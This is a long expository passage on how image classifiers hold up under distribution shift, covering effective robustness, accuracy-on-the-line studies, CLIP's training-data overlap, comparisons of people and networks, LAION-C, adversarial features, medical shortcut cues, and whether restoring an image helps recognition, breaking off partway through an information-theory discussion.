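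The choice of images can strongly affect a test's results. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found that networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than that ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy climbs steeply among networks above that level. The change occurs at that level because the ResNet-50's errors determined which images were kept.

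### Effective robustness

On corrupted images, AlexNet and ResNet-50 ranked differently depending on whether one counted the accuracy lost in points or as a share. Effective robustness, which Lin and Heckel later used to compare MRI networks, gets round that choice. To define it, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 78 of them trained in the standard way, and plotted accuracy on each shifted test against accuracy on ordinary photographs. The standard models fall close to a straight line on the logit scale:

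logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It stretches the two ends of the scale, so that going from 98 to 99 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 51. If β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model is

ρ = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Suppose the line for some test is

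logit(shifted) = logit(ordinary) − 0.6

Subtracting 0.6 from the log odds multiplies the odds by 0.55. Model A is right on 80 percent of ordinary photographs, which is odds of 4 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 2.2 to 1 on the shifted photographs, or 68.7 percent. Model A actually scores 72 percent, so its effective robustness is 3.3 percentage points. Model B is right on 90 percent of ordinary photographs and scores 83.2 percent on the shifted ones, exactly as the line predicts, so its effective robustness is zero even though it is more accurate than Model A on both sets.

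Some researchers now use the same name for a simpler measure, the shifted accuracy divided by the ordinary accuracy. That ratio is 0.900 for model A and 0.924 for model B, so it ranks them in the opposite order. The next table shows why, using four imaginary models that lie exactly on the line.

| Ordinary accuracy (%) | Predicted shifted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
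| 50 | 35.4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 68.7 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 90 | 83.2 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 95 | 91.2 | 0 | 0.96 |

The ratio rises with ordinary accuracy alone. Ponnock (2026) uses it in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* and warns that it differs from the older definition. The two definitions rank models with equal ordinary accuracy in the same order, which covers Ponnock's main comparisons. But among 15 networks in the same study that stopped training at different times, the ratio rose with training time (correlation 0.978), while the quantity defined by Taori and colleagues tended to fall. A reader who meets the term in a recent paper has to check which quantity it refers to.

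A training method can give a network positive effective robustness and still lower its score on the test in question. Taori and colleagues measured how often small differences between neighbouring video frames cause a classifier to make mistakes. On one such test, networks trained to resist image changes designed to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower than the same network without that training, because their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness, and regard a method as useful only if both figures are positive.

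Most techniques for making networks robust did not raise their accuracy on newly collected images above the level predicted from their accuracy on the original test set, and robustness to computed alterations predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. These results answer the question left open by the photographs of screens and prints, at least for the models of 2020. The main technique that did help was training on larger and more varied data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. More images alone were not enough, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

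### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues studied how widely such lines occur, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". They trained or collected more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour matching to vision transformers. They used the probit scale, which behaves much like the logit scale, and measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted test that the line accounts for. R² was 0.996 from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for the satellite images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was above 0.99 for several newly collected tests.

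Changing the size of a network, the length of its training or the number of training images moved it along the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on new images. Where this holds, an engineer can improve accuracy on new images by improving ordinary accuracy, which is far easier to measure.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new images does not hold everywhere. On the wildlife camera images, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks without that pretraining, for which R² was only 0.536. On the tissue slides, there was almost no linear relationship. Models that were right on 95 percent of slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent (chance level) to 95 percent at the new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs did not remove this spread.

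### When higher ordinary accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is still a harmless guide if the correlation is weak, but a negative correlation would make it a bad one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found negative correlations on the same tissue slides. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting values, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one.

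The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained many copies of the last layer together, penalizing copies that relied on the same features. These copies covered a wider range of accuracies. In some networks, ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data rose together up to a point, after which accuracy on shifted data fell while ordinary accuracy kept rising. Lin and Heckel's MRI network similarly got worse on knees while still improving slowly on brains.

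Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends vanished and the points formed a vertical band. They also found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets, using standard training methods. One is Waterbirds, in which the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. On two of the datasets, choosing the training pass with the best ordinary accuracy clearly sacrificed shifted accuracy. Researchers who select models by ordinary accuracy, as many benchmarks recommend, can therefore discard the models that work best on shifted data without testing them on it.

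In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that shifted accuracy can fall as ordinary accuracy rises when networks memorise wrong labels and the data contain cues that stop working after the shift. They first trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, flipped some labels at random, and trained the networks until they matched every training label, including the wrong ones. The shifted test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but one fell as the other rose when many were wrong.

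They repeated this with more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. With a label noise rate of one half, networks that memorised all the training data showed a negative correlation. The correlation was positive without label noise, or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the noise. The misleading link between region and label was therefore not enough by itself to make the correlation negative.

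To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use some irrelevant detail that sets that image apart, and the more such details it uses, the more a shift can disturb it. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for classifiers that add up weighted features. Let m be the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in size, and let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights. Let σ bound the randomness of the shift and C be the largest margin by which the classifier accepts an image. If C is at most mτγ, the shift turns a correct acceptance into an error with probability at least

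1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)

With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, the probability is at least 71 percent for 40 irrelevant features and above 99.9 percent for 100. In the simulations, adding training data with some wrong labels raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data, because it also gave the model more labels to memorise.

A usable dataset would have a label noise rate far below one half, so the satellite experiment shows that the reversal can happen, but not that it is common. The result on the slides is more troubling because Teney and colleagues altered neither the labels nor the images.

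### Whether the line hides misleading cues

Accuracy on the line seems to suggest that models don't rely heavily on misleading cues. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the usual example of such a cue, in which most photographs of cows include pasture and most of camels include sand, so a model may learn to call any animal on grass a cow. The argument is that if models relied heavily on such cues, the most accurate ones should do badly on new data, but on most benchmarks they do well.

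Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that most benchmarks never test reliance on the cue. Suppose the background indicates the right animal in 95 percent of the training photographs and 80 percent of a new collection, while the animal's shape does so in 75 percent of both. A model that uses only the background scores 95 percent on the first set and 80 percent on the second, and a model that uses only shape scores 75 percent on both. The background model is more accurate on both sets, so a line through the two models slopes upward when accuracy on the new set is plotted against accuracy on the original. The order on the new set reverses only if the background is right less than 75 percent of the time there.

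Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on such cues, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They find that most leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line. They suggest finding better benchmarks by looking for events, such as a pandemic, that changed the data by themselves.

The argument limits what a benchmark can show about cues, but the benchmark is still useful. A conservation group that moves its cameras to a new forest wants to know how many animals the model will name correctly there, whichever cues it uses. The argument matters when researchers use the same benchmark to judge methods for removing misleading cues, because a method that removes them can score lower than ordinary training.

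Even a benchmark with a clear line may contain images on which the better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a program, OODSelect, to look for them. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and record which shifted images each one gets right.
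2. Fix a number of images, S, and give each shifted image a weight between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the chosen images as low as possible, with a penalty if the weights do not add up to S.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the choice.

The researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with disorders of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest region. For photographs from a new wildlife camera, the correlation was 0.89 over the full set and −0.77 on 1,000 chosen images (16 percent of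 the set). For a test that moves from photographs and paintings to sketches, the subset the program found with a clearly negative correlation was only 6 percent of the images.

A program that searches for a subset of images with a negative correlation will tend to find one, so its result should be compared with other subsets. Randomly chosen subsets still had a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the program was not just selecting hard or mislabelled images.

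The size of the harm in the negative subsets is less clear, because a correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep. Accuracy over all the X-rays is a weighted average of accuracy on the 55,000 chosen images and on the other 16,433. For overall accuracy to rise while accuracy on the larger group falls, accuracy on the smaller group has to rise more than three times as steeply. The better models may therefore lose only a little on most patients and gain a lot on the rest. Salaudeen and colleagues are also more cautious in the published version of the paper, where they write that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of pooling, than in an earlier version, where they wrote that it often is.

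### CLIP and the overlap with training data

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy with a line fitted to the accuracies of other models. The comparison is fair only if the test differs equally from every model's training data. Comparisons with CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, do not meet this condition. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, and it can classify a picture without ImageNet training by choosing the description, such as "a photo of a cat", that fits best.

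In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Alec Radford and colleagues reported that one version of CLIP scored 76.2 percent on ImageNet, the same as a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. CLIP scored 72.3 percent on ObjectNet against the ResNet's 32.6, and 88.9 percent on ImageNet-R against 37.7. Its lead was only 5.8 points on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs are the most like ImageNet's. No earlier model had exceeded the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score by so much.

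CLIP differed from the older networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, where they came from, the use of captions in training, the use of text when classifying, and the training objective. To separate the effect of captions from that of the images, they recovered the original Flickr text for part of ImageNet and trained on the same pictures with either captions or labels. The variety of the training images was the main cause, and the other four contributed little or nothing. This fits what Taori and colleagues had found with older networks.

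More varied training data can improve test results because the network learns features that carry over to unfamiliar images, or simply because the data include images like those in the test. For example, a cartoon of a dog is out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet, whose collectors told workers to avoid drawings, but probably not for one trained on a broad sample of web images, which would include many cartoon dogs.

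Zhouxing Shi and colleagues argued in 2023 that the line itself has to take this into account. Their version of effective robustness predicts shifted accuracy from accuracy on several ordinary test sets, one for each kind of training data, instead of from ImageNet alone. Suppose the prediction is

logit(shifted) = ½ logit(ImageNet) + ½ logit(web images) − 0.6

and two models both score 76 percent on ImageNet. If one scores 40 percent on web images and the other 76, the predictions are 44 and 63 percent. A line based on ImageNet alone would give both models the same prediction and count the 19-point difference as robustness. When Shi and colleagues applied their measure to real models, the apparent advantage of CLIP and similar models shrank.

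A more direct test is to remove the overlapping images and train again. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this in 2023 with LAION, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. For each test picture, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training picture was. A CLIP model trained on the rest lost accuracy on some tests, but its overall performance stayed high, so close matches to the test pictures explain only part of CLIP's results. They also tried dropping the images unlike the test pictures, and a model trained on the remaining 100 million, a quarter of the collection, matched the original model on the shifted tests.

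That filter removed the drawings most like the test pictures but left many others, so the model could still learn what drawings look like. In 2024 the same group removed the whole style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* describes two new subsets of LAION, one with only natural photographs and one with only renditions such as paintings and sketches. CLIP models trained on one kind did much worse on the other, and a large part of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended on having trained on renditions.

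The two experiments are compatible. CLIP needs training examples in the style of the test pictures, but not near-copies of the pictures themselves. A high score on ImageNet-R is therefore weak evidence that CLIP would perform well on a style missing from its training data.

Smaller models can have the same problem when they start from a pretrained network. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, finds that starting from weights trained on ImageNet labels leaks information about the test images. The leak is clearest when those images resemble ImageNet and absent when they are very different. Training from scratch would avoid it, but many of the usual test collections are too small for that, and few people who build real systems would give up pretraining.

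## Comparing machines with people, and the cues only machines use

Whether a score of 50 percent on corrupted images is good depends on how hard the images are to recognize. Testing people and models on the same images gives a standard for judging such scores. It also shows whether people and models fail on the same images.

### The laboratory method

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, used a procedure that later studies adapted:

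1. An image appears on a screen for 200 milliseconds.
2. A noise pattern replaces it for another 200 milliseconds. This limits how long the brain can keep processing the image, because the networks in the study passed each image through their layers only once.
3. The volunteer clicks on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair.
4. A network classifies the same image. A program adds up its probabilities for all the ImageNet classes that belong to each category, such as the many dog breeds, and takes the category with the largest total.

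Random guessing scores 6.25 percent. The researchers ran 12 experiments, most with five or six volunteers, and collected 82,880 answers.

People and the three networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on every other corruption, by a little at low contrast and by a lot under noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image as a bottle.

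Networks trained on one corruption beat people on that corruption but gained little on others. A ResNet-50 trained on images with scattered black and white pixels scored near chance on uniform noise, although the two look very similar to a person. Training on eight corruptions at once gave only 11 to 14 percent accuracy on a type of noise left out of training, compared with over 70 percent for a network trained on that noise.

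These results are now out of date. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), a review by Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos, describes a 2021 retest with 52 networks, 17 sets of unusual images and more than 85,000 human answers. The best networks had closed much of the gap with people, but none came close to people on blurred images.

### Texture and shape

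One explanation for the early gap was that networks recognised objects by texture rather than shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using a program that repaints one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 such images and asked volunteers which category they saw, telling them there was no right answer. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 percent matched the shape for people, 42.9 percent for AlexNet and 22.1 percent for ResNet-50.

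The researchers then repainted ImageNet's training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs chose the shape 81 percent of the time. It also did better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on almost every corruption except blur, but its accuracy on clean photographs fell from 76.1 to 60.2 percent. Training on both the repainted and original photographs, then again on the originals alone, removed this loss.

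Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the explanation. They point out that the repainting covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage, and that the borrowed textures still contained pieces of outline. Also, the volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

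Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut the image into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling a 3×3 grid mainly disturbs the overall shape, and shuffling a 6×6 grid also breaks up the parts. The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy each observer kept.

| Observer | Texture smoothed | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Colour removed |
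|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The researchers conclude that the networks rely mainly on local shape. But the treatments are not equally strong. By the researchers' measurements, this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing observers within a column is therefore safer than comparing across columns. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by only 2 percent, so this network depended more than people on fine surface detail. The modern version has the same design but lost less accuracy in every column, so the weakness came at least partly from training.

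### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure how far their mistakes coincide. Let c_obs be the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes were independent, observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree in this sense on a share

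c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 images right. They would agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 of the images by chance. If they share 8 of their 20 mistakes, both are right on 68 images and both are wrong on 8, so c_obs is 0.76 and κ is 0.08/0.32 = 0.25. If they shared all 20 mistakes, κ would be 1.

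On the images with conflicting shape and texture, consistency averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. Networks resembled each other far more, with a consistency of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S. Although CORnet-S is modelled on the brain's visual areas, it was no closer to people than ResNet-50 was.

Differences in accuracy complicate the comparison, because a model can appear less human simply by making fewer mistakes. If the model in the example were right on 95 images and the person on 80, κ could not exceed 0.35, even if the person also misclassified all five images the model got wrong.

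Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that when a model and a person are equally accurate, a κ of 0.25 is what would result if the model copied the person's success or failure on a quarter of the images and was independent on the rest. They also repeatedly resampled the data from the 2021 retest to measure how much its scores depend on the particular images. People still agreed with each other more than with any model, but the uncertainty ranges of models ranked next to each other overlapped. Many published rankings of models by human likeness rest on too little data to separate the models. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer and accuracies near 75 percent.

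### LAION-C: corruptions that web images are unlikely to contain

Blur, noise and JPEG damage were unfamiliar to networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found images resembling those in ImageNet-C within LAION, the public collection of web images. A web-trained model that does well on ImageNet-C may therefore have seen similar images during training. They designed six corruptions that are too artificial to be common on the web:

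- Mosaic rebuilds the image from small unrelated photographs of matching colour.
- Glitch shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

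Each corruption has five strengths. The test uses 273 photographs from each of 16 broad categories, or more than 130,000 images after corruption.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models. They also tested two general models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now long superseded, on a sample of the images. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers in the laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, much longer than in the 2018 experiments, and earned bonuses for high scores. Beforehand, they practised on images with corruptions other than the six in the test.

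The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G and EVA02-L are large vision transformers. The last two rows show ViT-H, a web-trained transformer, before and after further training on the six corruptions.

| Observer | Lines | Mosaic | Glitch | Stickers | Shapes | Checkerboard | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 43.6 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 29.1 | 34.3 | 53.1 | 47.0 |
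| Best person | 55.3 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 35.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 55.2 |
| EVA-G | 53.6 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.4 | 81.0 | 97.2 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 58.2 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 40.6 | 76.4 | 93.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.4 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 80.1 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 7.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 19.9 |
| ViT-H before | 51.2 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 24.6 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 57.3 |
| ViT-H after | 93.6 | 80.6 | 96.8 | 67.4 | 89.8 | 97.8 | 87.7 |

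The best models now match or beat the best people, but their lead comes from only three of the six corruptions tested. On mosaic, lines and glitch, EVA02-L averages 63 percent and the best people 64. On the other three, it averages 70 percent and the best people 47. The averages for the best people combine scores from different volunteers, because each volunteer saw only two corruptions.

The high scores on stickers and shapes need interpretation. Stickers hide between 66 and 92 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues suggest that models name it partly from what remains of the background. This is a legitimate way to get the right answer, but it depends on objects appearing in their usual surroundings, such as a boat on water.

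A low score could also mean that a corruption had destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. Li and colleagues tested this by training ViT-H further on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same corruptions, which raised its average accuracy from 57 to 88 percent. Most of the images therefore still contained enough information for a correct answer, and at least 30 points of the original shortfall came from unfamiliarity with the corruptions rather than lost information. The retrained model still did badly only on the strongest mosaic and sticker images. People might also improve with practice, but the experiment did not test that.

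There is good but indirect evidence that LAION-C's corruptions are new to web-trained models. Models do worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, and by a standard measure of distance between sets of image features, LAION is about 70 from LAION-C and 40 from ImageNet-C. Neither result rules out similar images somewhere in the training data, but a high score on LAION-C is still much better evidence of generalisation than a high score on blur.

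The models' errors still differ from people's. Li and colleagues report error consistencies (κ) between 0 and 0.4 (0.15 to 0.45 in the caption of their plot) and conclude that the models succeed by different strategies. That is plausible, but κ alone is weak evidence for it here. Given the overall accuracies of EVA-G and the average person, κ could not exceed about 0.6 even with the greatest possible overlap in their mistakes. Also, only one person viewed each image, so the experiment cannot measure how consistent two people would be on these images. The models' large advantage on hidden objects is more direct evidence of a different strategy.

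### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A model may succeed by using information that people miss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary photographs are full of such information. It starts from adversarial examples, which are images with a tiny computed change that makes a network give the wrong label. The paper proposes that these changes alter real patterns that help to identify objects but are too faint for people to notice. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as flaws in the networks.

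They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an opponent has made the most harmful small change δ to every image:

average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a faint pattern gives f = +1 in 90 percent of cat pictures and f = −1 in 90 percent of dog pictures. The average of y·f(x) is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the pattern is very useful. If an invisible change can flip the sign of f in any picture, the worst-case average is −1, so the pattern is not robust.

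To find out whether such patterns exist in real photographs, they ran a relabelling experiment:

1. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Compute a tiny change that makes an ordinary network label the photograph "cat". To a person it still shows a dog.
3. Store the changed photograph with the label "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
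4. Train a new network on these photographs alone.
5. Test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on slightly altered photographs whose labels all look wrong to a person. When the new labels were chosen at random, the network was right on 63.3 percent of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, where guessing gives 10 percent. This suggests that the tiny changes carry information useful for recognizing real objects. In a harsher version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so the visible content consistently matched the wrong answer. The network still scored 43.7 percent.

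They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features used by a network that resists small changes. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was also fairly resistant. The fragility therefore comes partly from the data, not only from the training method.

This is strong evidence that networks can learn from patterns people do not see, but such patterns do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have constructed some that contain no useful pattern, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs". The test photographs also came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the experiment cannot show whether the patterns would still work with another camera.

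### Whether the cues survive a new hospital or camera

Medicine provides some evidence on this, because researchers can check a model's answer against the patient's record. When tested on retinal photographs from elsewhere, the model that identified sex from UK Biobank's photographs kept most of its advantage over guessing, so most of what it had learned also applied outside that collection.

Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported a similar result for race in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022. Their networks predicted patients' recorded race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. They measured success by the area under the curve, the chance that a network ranks a random patient from a group above a random patient from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5, and the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including some from sources outside their training data. Body-mass index,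 one possible explanation, scored only 0.55 by itself. The signal also persisted when the researchers filtered out coarse or fine detail, so it was not confined to one faint pattern. Such robustness can be undesirable, because a diagnostic model could use race in ways that nobody reading its output would notice.

Other invisible cues come from the equipment. John Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that a network could identify the hospital system where a chest X-ray was taken with more than 99.9 percent accuracy. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital in the training data, traces of that hospital's scanner help to predict it. At a hospital outside the training data, those traces are absent or no longer correlate with the disease.

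Even a cue that people can see, such as colour, can fail when the equipment changes. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical collections and found that removing colour substantially lowered accuracy on all but the chest X-rays, which have no colour. On tissue slides, colour depends partly on the stain and the scanner. This may be one reason why models that did equally well on slides from familiar hospitals differed so widely at a new one, though Burgert and colleagues did not test their networks at new hospitals.

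A model can score well at one hospital by using either signals from the patient's body or signals left by the scanner. Testing it at several outside hospitals can show which it relies on, provided that their equipment and patients really differ.

### When invisible patterns mislead

Patterns that help on average can still cause errors on particular photographs, even when those photographs come from the same source as the training data. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist small changes to an image computed to cause errors, which should rely less on fragile patterns.

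| Which network was right | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Only the ordinary network | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Only the resistant network | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.6% |

Across 17 such comparisons with different networks, the resistant network was right and the ordinary one wrong on 3 to 5 percent of the photographs. Zhang and colleagues argue that fragile patterns misled the ordinary network on these images. When they removed fine detail, the ordinary network correctly labelled 31.8 percent of the 2,140 photographs it had got wrong.

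This is not a practical remedy, because the same filter made the ordinary network fail on 14.9 percent of the photographs that both networks had got right. It created about 4,900 errors in that group and corrected about 680 in the other. On ImageNet's own photographs, fine detail helps the network far more often than it causes errors.

The explanation in terms of misleading patterns is also not fully established. Any two networks make some different mistakes, and a small change to an image can correct an answer that was only narrowly wrong. Trimming 2 percent from the edges removed 738 photographs from the misled group and added 873 others, as would also happen if many were borderline cases. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail from a photograph in the misled group to another picture, the wrong answer carried over only 0.17 percent of the time, so the effect of the detail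 depended on the rest of the image.

For robustness, changes in which photographs fail matter more than how many fail. If a slight crop can change which ones fail, a new camera could too, and known failures from one camera would be a poor guide to failures on the next.

### Training models on human judgements of similarity

If some of the cues that only machines use are fragile, making models more like people might make them more robust. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, later published in *Nature*, tried this with judgements about which objects belong together. An ordinary network may place a lizard close to a plant because their colours and textures match, whereas people group it with other animals. Their method, AligNet, works as follows:

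1. Start from an existing collection of human answers, in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out.
2. Adjust a large vision model until it predicts these choices. This "teacher" matched 61.7 percent of them, close to the limit of 66.7 percent set by disagreement between people.
3. Have the teacher judge a large number of new triplets of ImageNet photographs.
4. Train other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgements, including how uncertain it was.

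The trained networks agreed with people much more, especially on broad distinctions such as animals versus objects. On triplets testing these distinctions, they matched the majority human choice 66 to 69 percent of the time, up from a range of 36 to 57 percent.

The networks also did better on shifted images. Accuracy rose for every network on all four BREEDS tests, which change the subgroups within each class, for example by training on some breeds of dog and testing on others. It also rose for every network on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points. When the networks learned new classes from one example per class, results improved in 32 of 40 cases.

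The BREEDS gains are the least surprising, because a network that has learned to group animals as people do should more easily recognise an unfamiliar breed as a dog. ImageNet-A is a more independent check, since its photographs are simply ones that an earlier network got wrong. Neither test involves a new scanner or heavy corruption, so it is unknown whether the network would also do better under those conditions.

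These gains are compatible with the results on LAION-C, where the strongest models beat people but make different mistakes. A network can learn from human judgements which objects belong together without being limited in the cues it uses to recognise them. AligNet does not remove the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, so its success is not evidence that removing them would help.

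## Does restoring an image first help a machine recognise what is in it?

Researchers can often test whether restoring a photograph was useful even when they have no clean reference image. If someone has marked every car in a photograph of a hazy street, researchers can count how many a recognition system finds before and after restoration, without relying on no-reference quality scores. A gain still needs careful interpretation, because restoration cannot add information about the scene.

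### Processing an image adds no information

Let c be the correct label for a scene, y the recording and x̂ the restored image. A restoration model computes x̂ from y alone, so x̂ can depend on the scene only through y. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then guarantees that

I(c; x̂) ≤ I(c; y)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves a matching result for two classes, that the best possible classifier for restored images never makes fewer errors than the best possible classifier for the recordings.

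The restoration model's prior does not overcome this limit, because it consists of general information about scenes that the best possible classifier already uses. If a digit on a number plate looks equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, a generative model may turn it into a crisp 3. A digit-reading program will then output "3" with high confidence, but it will be right only half the time.

### Why restoration can help anyway

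Real recognisers fall short of the best possible one, so restoration can help a fixed recogniser without adding any information, by moving its input closer to the images it trained on. Suppose a program classifies a lamp as lit when its pixel value exceeds 100, which works on photographs where lit lamps measure 160 and unlit ones 60. If dim light halves every value, a lit lamp measures 80 and the program classifies it as unlit. Doubling the brightness fixes this, and so would lowering the threshold to 50.

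Turgeman and Tirer asked whether processing can also help when there is no distribution shift, because the classifier trains on the same kind of degraded image that it will meet in use. In their mathematical model, an image is a list of d numbers. The two classes have averages μ and −μ, and every number contains noise of variance σ². The classifier estimates each average from N training images and assigns a new image to the nearer one. For large d, its error rate is approximately

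Q(√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)))

where S = ‖μ‖²/σ² measures how well separated the classes are, and Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

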